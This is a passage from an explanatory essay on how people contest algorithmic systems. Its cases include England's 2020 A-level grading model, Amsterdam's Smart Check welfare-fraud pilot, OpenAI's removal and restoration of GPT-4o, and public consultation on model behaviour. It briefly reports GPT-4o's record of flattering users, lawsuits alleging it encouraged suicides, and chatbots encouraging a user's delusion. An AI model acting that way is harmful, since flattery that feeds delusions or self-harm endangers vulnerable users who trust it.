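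Pi and colleagues derived these factors from the same cases they are meant to explain, so other researchers would need to test them on new disputes. They also relied on public sources, which reveal little about why an organisation gave way. They coded 16 cases in which an organisation abandoned a system or feature, and only five in which it made a technical repair. This difference is weak evidence that organisations find it easier to drop a system than to repair it, because some of the cases came from research on discontinued systems and quiet repairs seldom make the news.

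### Why four disputes ended quickly

Pi and colleagues single out four disputes that ended within a year. Stanford's hospitals dropped an algorithm that had left frontline staff out of the first wave of covid vaccinations. An eating disorders charity shut down its chatbot, and a South Korean company suspended one called Lee Luda that had produced hate speech. The British government reversed its decision on A-level grades. In all four cases the harm was immediate, people knew who had caused it, and the organisation had a cheap alternative.

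The explanation fits these four better than the rest of the data. The study codes 13 disputes as ending in the year they began, and in three of those the challengers got at most a symbolic response. San Francisco's ban on facial recognition by city agencies was also quick, although campaigners were trying to prevent harm that had not yet happened.

English students take A-levels at about 18, and universities use the grades to choose among them. In March 2020 the government cancelled the exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, asked teachers for the grade each student would probably have got and for a ranking of the students in each subject. Ofqual expected teachers to be generous, so for larger classes its model used only their rankings. It took each school's recent grades in the subject, adjusted them for how well the current students had done in earlier exams, and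 distributed them by rank. If nobody at a school had recently earned the top grade in chemistry, its best chemist was unlikely to get one in 2020. For very small classes the model used the teachers' grades, which tended to help private schools.

Ofqual heard objections before it issued any grades. In April the Royal Statistical Society offered two experts, but they would not accept the confidentiality agreement Ofqual wanted. In July a parliamentary committee warned of possible bias and asked Ofqual to publish the model. Ofqual did not publish the details until 13 August, the day students received their results.

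Nearly 40 per cent of the grades were lower than the teachers' assessments. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the results "robust" and "dependable". Students could not appeal for themselves. Schools could appeal, mainly over wrong data or unrepresentative past results, but nobody could argue that the method itself was unfair. The government had promised that students could rely on their mock exams instead. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them the same day. By then students were protesting outside the education ministry and lawyers were threatening to sue. Scotland had already abandoned its own adjusted grades.

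On 17 August Ofqual and the government gave every student the teacher's grade, or the model's if that was higher. The head of Ofqual resigned, and the education ministry's most senior civil servant lost his job.

The government could act in four days because it already had the teachers' grades. Using them was easy for the government but caused problems for others. The share of A-levels with one of the top two grades rose from about 25 per cent in 2019 to about 38 per cent, and some students had to wait a year because some popular university courses had already filled up.

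### Objecting before launch in Amsterdam

Welfare recipients in Amsterdam had much longer to object than Ofqual's critics, who had a few months and little access to the model. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes Smart Check, a model the city began designing in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that might contain serious errors. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, since more than half of their investigations of applications found nothing wrong.

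The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved Smart Check, but the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project. The council had first heard about it in autumn 2021. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the council had three concerns. It thought that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and that using so much personal data was disproportionate, given that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the city running algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

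The city accepted the objection to a rule and removed age and other variables that could introduce bias, but it continued despite the objection to the system's use. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members were "very scared there was going to be another scandal". They had some reason to be, as the national childcare benefits scandal had brought down the Dutch government the year before.

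In May 2022 the city's analysts found that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as other applicants. They reweighted the cases in the training data until Dutch and foreign applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that this could still leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

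In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and an employee checked each label, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women. It also flagged more applications than the city had wanted and was no better than caseworkers at choosing which to investigate, the Pulitzer Center reports. The summary by openresearch.amsterdam is more favorable, describing fewer false alarms, apparently better performance and an inconclusive test for bias. The journalists' account deserves more weight because they had obtained several versions of the model and data on real applicants. In both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination.

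Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council later agreed. The project had cost roughly €535,000. Citizens did change the list of variables, and their role was crucial according to the platform's summary, but for 20 months the city had ignored their main demand. It stopped only after its own bias test had poor results, and it would probably have continued if they had been better.

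Stopping the model did not make the checks fair. Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, although the city's analysis had found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, which the city has since discontinued, said the council had always considered the old process discriminatory.

### Residents and camera cars

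Amsterdam also uses cars with cameras to check whether drivers have paid for parking. A human inspector looks at four photos before the city issues a fine, and drivers have six weeks to appeal on a website that shows them the photos. The appeal process works for someone who was only unloading a sofa. But the city also uses the cars to find stolen vehicles, and has explored using them to tax outdoor advertising and spot rubbish. A resident can't object to these new uses by appealing a parking fine.

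Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Contestable Camera Cars*, made a video of an imaginary camera car that residents could challenge, and showed it to 17 civil servants who worked with AI in Amsterdam. They also describe five routes a challenge can take. In three of them, residents appeal against a decision, dispute how developers build the system, or dispute the policy behind it. In the other two, the city studies all the appeals together and uses them to revise the software and the policy. Dorota's lender could use the same five routes, with its lending policy in place of the city's policy.

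The civil servants were concerned that the residents who take part may not represent everyone else, that the city may lack the staff and skills, and that the new routes need to fit in with existing democratic institutions. Smart Check supports the last point, since the elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. The study is a design proposal, and Alfrink and colleagues interviewed officials rather than residents, so it doesn't show that residents would use the routes or that the city would listen.

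### A protest and a survey at OpenAI

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's list of models. Many people objected online. Some had built their work around the old model, and others felt they had lost a friend. Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised within about a day to restore GPT-4o for paying users, and the company did so within a week. He also promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

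Several of the conditions Pi and colleagues describe applied here. Users were visible and knew who had removed the model, and OpenAI still had it running. Many were also paying customers who could leave. OpenAI had published no procedure for objections, so users had to complain loudly enough for the chief executive to notice.

Users protested again at the second removal, but OpenAI went ahead. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, explaining that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day and that their feedback had helped it make newer models warmer and easier to customise. The percentage was not a strong argument. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o, so a share of all users would understate its popularity among those who had the choice, and 0.1 per cent of several hundred million people is still several hundred thousand.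 Two weeks was also short notice for people who had grown attached to the model.

GPT-4o's record of flattering people gave OpenAI a better argument. Families had sued the company, alleging that the model had encouraged their relatives to kill themselves. The model may have endangered some of the people who most wanted to keep it.

OpenAI consulted people very differently about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, and explained their choices. They did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking apply it to rank the same answers.

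The model's rankings agreed with people's about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI had earlier trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than reflect support for the document.

OpenAI's staff decided which proposals to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an AI vendor, reproduces one change. The new wording clarifies that ChatGPT may write political material about any politician or party for a broad audience, provided it does not exploit people's characteristics to manipulate them. Many participants also wanted ChatGPT to tailor political messages to particular readers, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of mass targeting. It postponed another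 popular proposal, erotica for consenting adults, until it had better safeguards.

The survey reached people who would never have joined a protest, and it collected their reasons. But participants could comment only on the prompts they saw, so none could ask OpenAI to keep or withdraw a model. OpenAI also acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with them. The protesters chose their own subject and won a quick reversal, though it lasted only six months. OpenAI made the final decision in both cases.

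### When objections conflict

People who object to the same system may want opposite things. Some ChatGPT users wanted GPT-4o back, while some bereaved families wanted it gone. A critic could argue that such disagreement makes any revision procedure useless, because the organisation can pick whichever objection suits it and claim to have listened.

The best reply is that an organisation can't please everyone, but it can explain its choice so that people can challenge its reasons. It can also reduce some conflicts by letting people choose settings, such as a warmer or cooler tone. That won't work for exam grades, where a better grade for one student may mean that another loses a university place.

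An organisation can also look for proposals that opposing groups both support. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes gathering the public's views through Polis, an online platform, and using them to train a language model. On Polis, people vote on each other's statements, and software groups people who vote alike, so organisers can see which statements are popular in every group.

Agreement is a poor guide, however, when a few people bear most of the harm. Amsterdam has about 35,000 welfare recipients among some 900,000 residents, so in a citywide vote on Smart Check, everyone else could have outvoted them by more than 20 to one. The people a system would investigate should have more say than those who would save a little tax, and no majority should be able to remove their protection from discrimination.

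### Campaigns, and people who stay silent

Suppose 5,000 people send Dorota's lender a trade association's form letter, while 12 people write their own. If the lender counts letters, the best-organised group will set its priorities. It could instead treat the 5,000 letters as one argument with many supporters, and judge that argument on its merits. To find out how common the complaint is, it can ask a random sample of applicants.

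But the lender should not hold it against objectors that they organised. The A-level students succeeded because they protested together, and people with little money or influence often have no other way to be heard. A campaign paid for by a rival lender is different, so the lender may reasonably ask who funded a campaign, though even a rival's campaign may have its facts right.

A more serious criticism is that a procedure that relies on objections neglects people who are too ill, frightened or dependent to object. As with ratings, those who respond differ from those who don't. The lender could pay advocates to speak for people who stay silent, test the system on cases like theirs, and accept objections from relatives and social workers. Representatives can misjudge what others want, but the Participation Council objected to the use of age about a year before the city tried the model on real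 applications.

Some people can't recognise that a system is harming them. If a chatbot encourages a man's delusion, he may give every answer a thumbs-up. The developer can't wait for him to object, so it has to look for the harm itself and show that the system is safe enough for people like him.

### Consultation that changes nothing

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on public policy, arranged forms of citizen participation on a ladder. She placed consultation among the rungs she called tokenism, because the people consulted have no assurance that anyone will act on their views. By that standard, both the Participation Council and OpenAI's survey were tokenism. Consultation can leave people worse off if it takes up their time and lets an organisation claim their support.

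However, the welfare recipients did get age removed from Smart Check, and later critics could cite their written advice. An organisation may also have good reasons to keep the final decision; for example, a hospital cannot let patients vote on the dose of a drug.

Organisations can avoid much of the problem by saying beforehand what is open to change. Amsterdam could have told the Participation Council in 2021 that it would drop Smart Check if the council opposed it, or that it wanted advice only on the variables. Either would have been more honest than asking for an opinion on the whole project and acting on part of it. The city could also have published in advance which test results would make it stop, so that critics could hold it to that commitment.

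### When to withdraw a system

Sometimes no change to the design will answer an objection. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), by researchers who worked alongside developers of AI for the German police, includes rejecting AI among the practices organisations should make room for. If a revision procedure can only produce a better version of the same system, it excludes everyone who objects to the system being used at all.

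A deployer that can't justify using a system to the people who bear the risk should withdraw it, however accurate it is. The deployer should also withdraw a system that causes serious harm nobody knows how to fix, or if it can't give people reasons or a proper review. If unsure, it can suspend the system while it investigates, especially if a wrong decision would be hard to reverse. Money already spent is not a reason to continue, although Pi and colleagues report that São Paulo's authorities defended facial recognition on the metro partly by arguing that abandoning it would cost more than keeping it.

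The deployer also has to compare the system with whatever would replace it. Critics of withdrawal point out that caseworkers are biased too, as Amsterdam's were. That is a good reason to reform the caseworkers' process, and it may be a reason to keep a model that is demonstrably fairer, which Smart Check wasn't. De Zwart suggested using the city's data instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. A mistake there would usually lead to an unnecessary letter rather than an investigation.

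Withdrawn systems can come back, so somebody has to keep checking. San Francisco banned its agencies from using facial recognition in 2019. According to a 2024 lawsuit, the police evaded the ban by having other people run the searches. In March 2024, the city's voters allowed the police to adopt new surveillance tools and wait up to a year before seeking approval.
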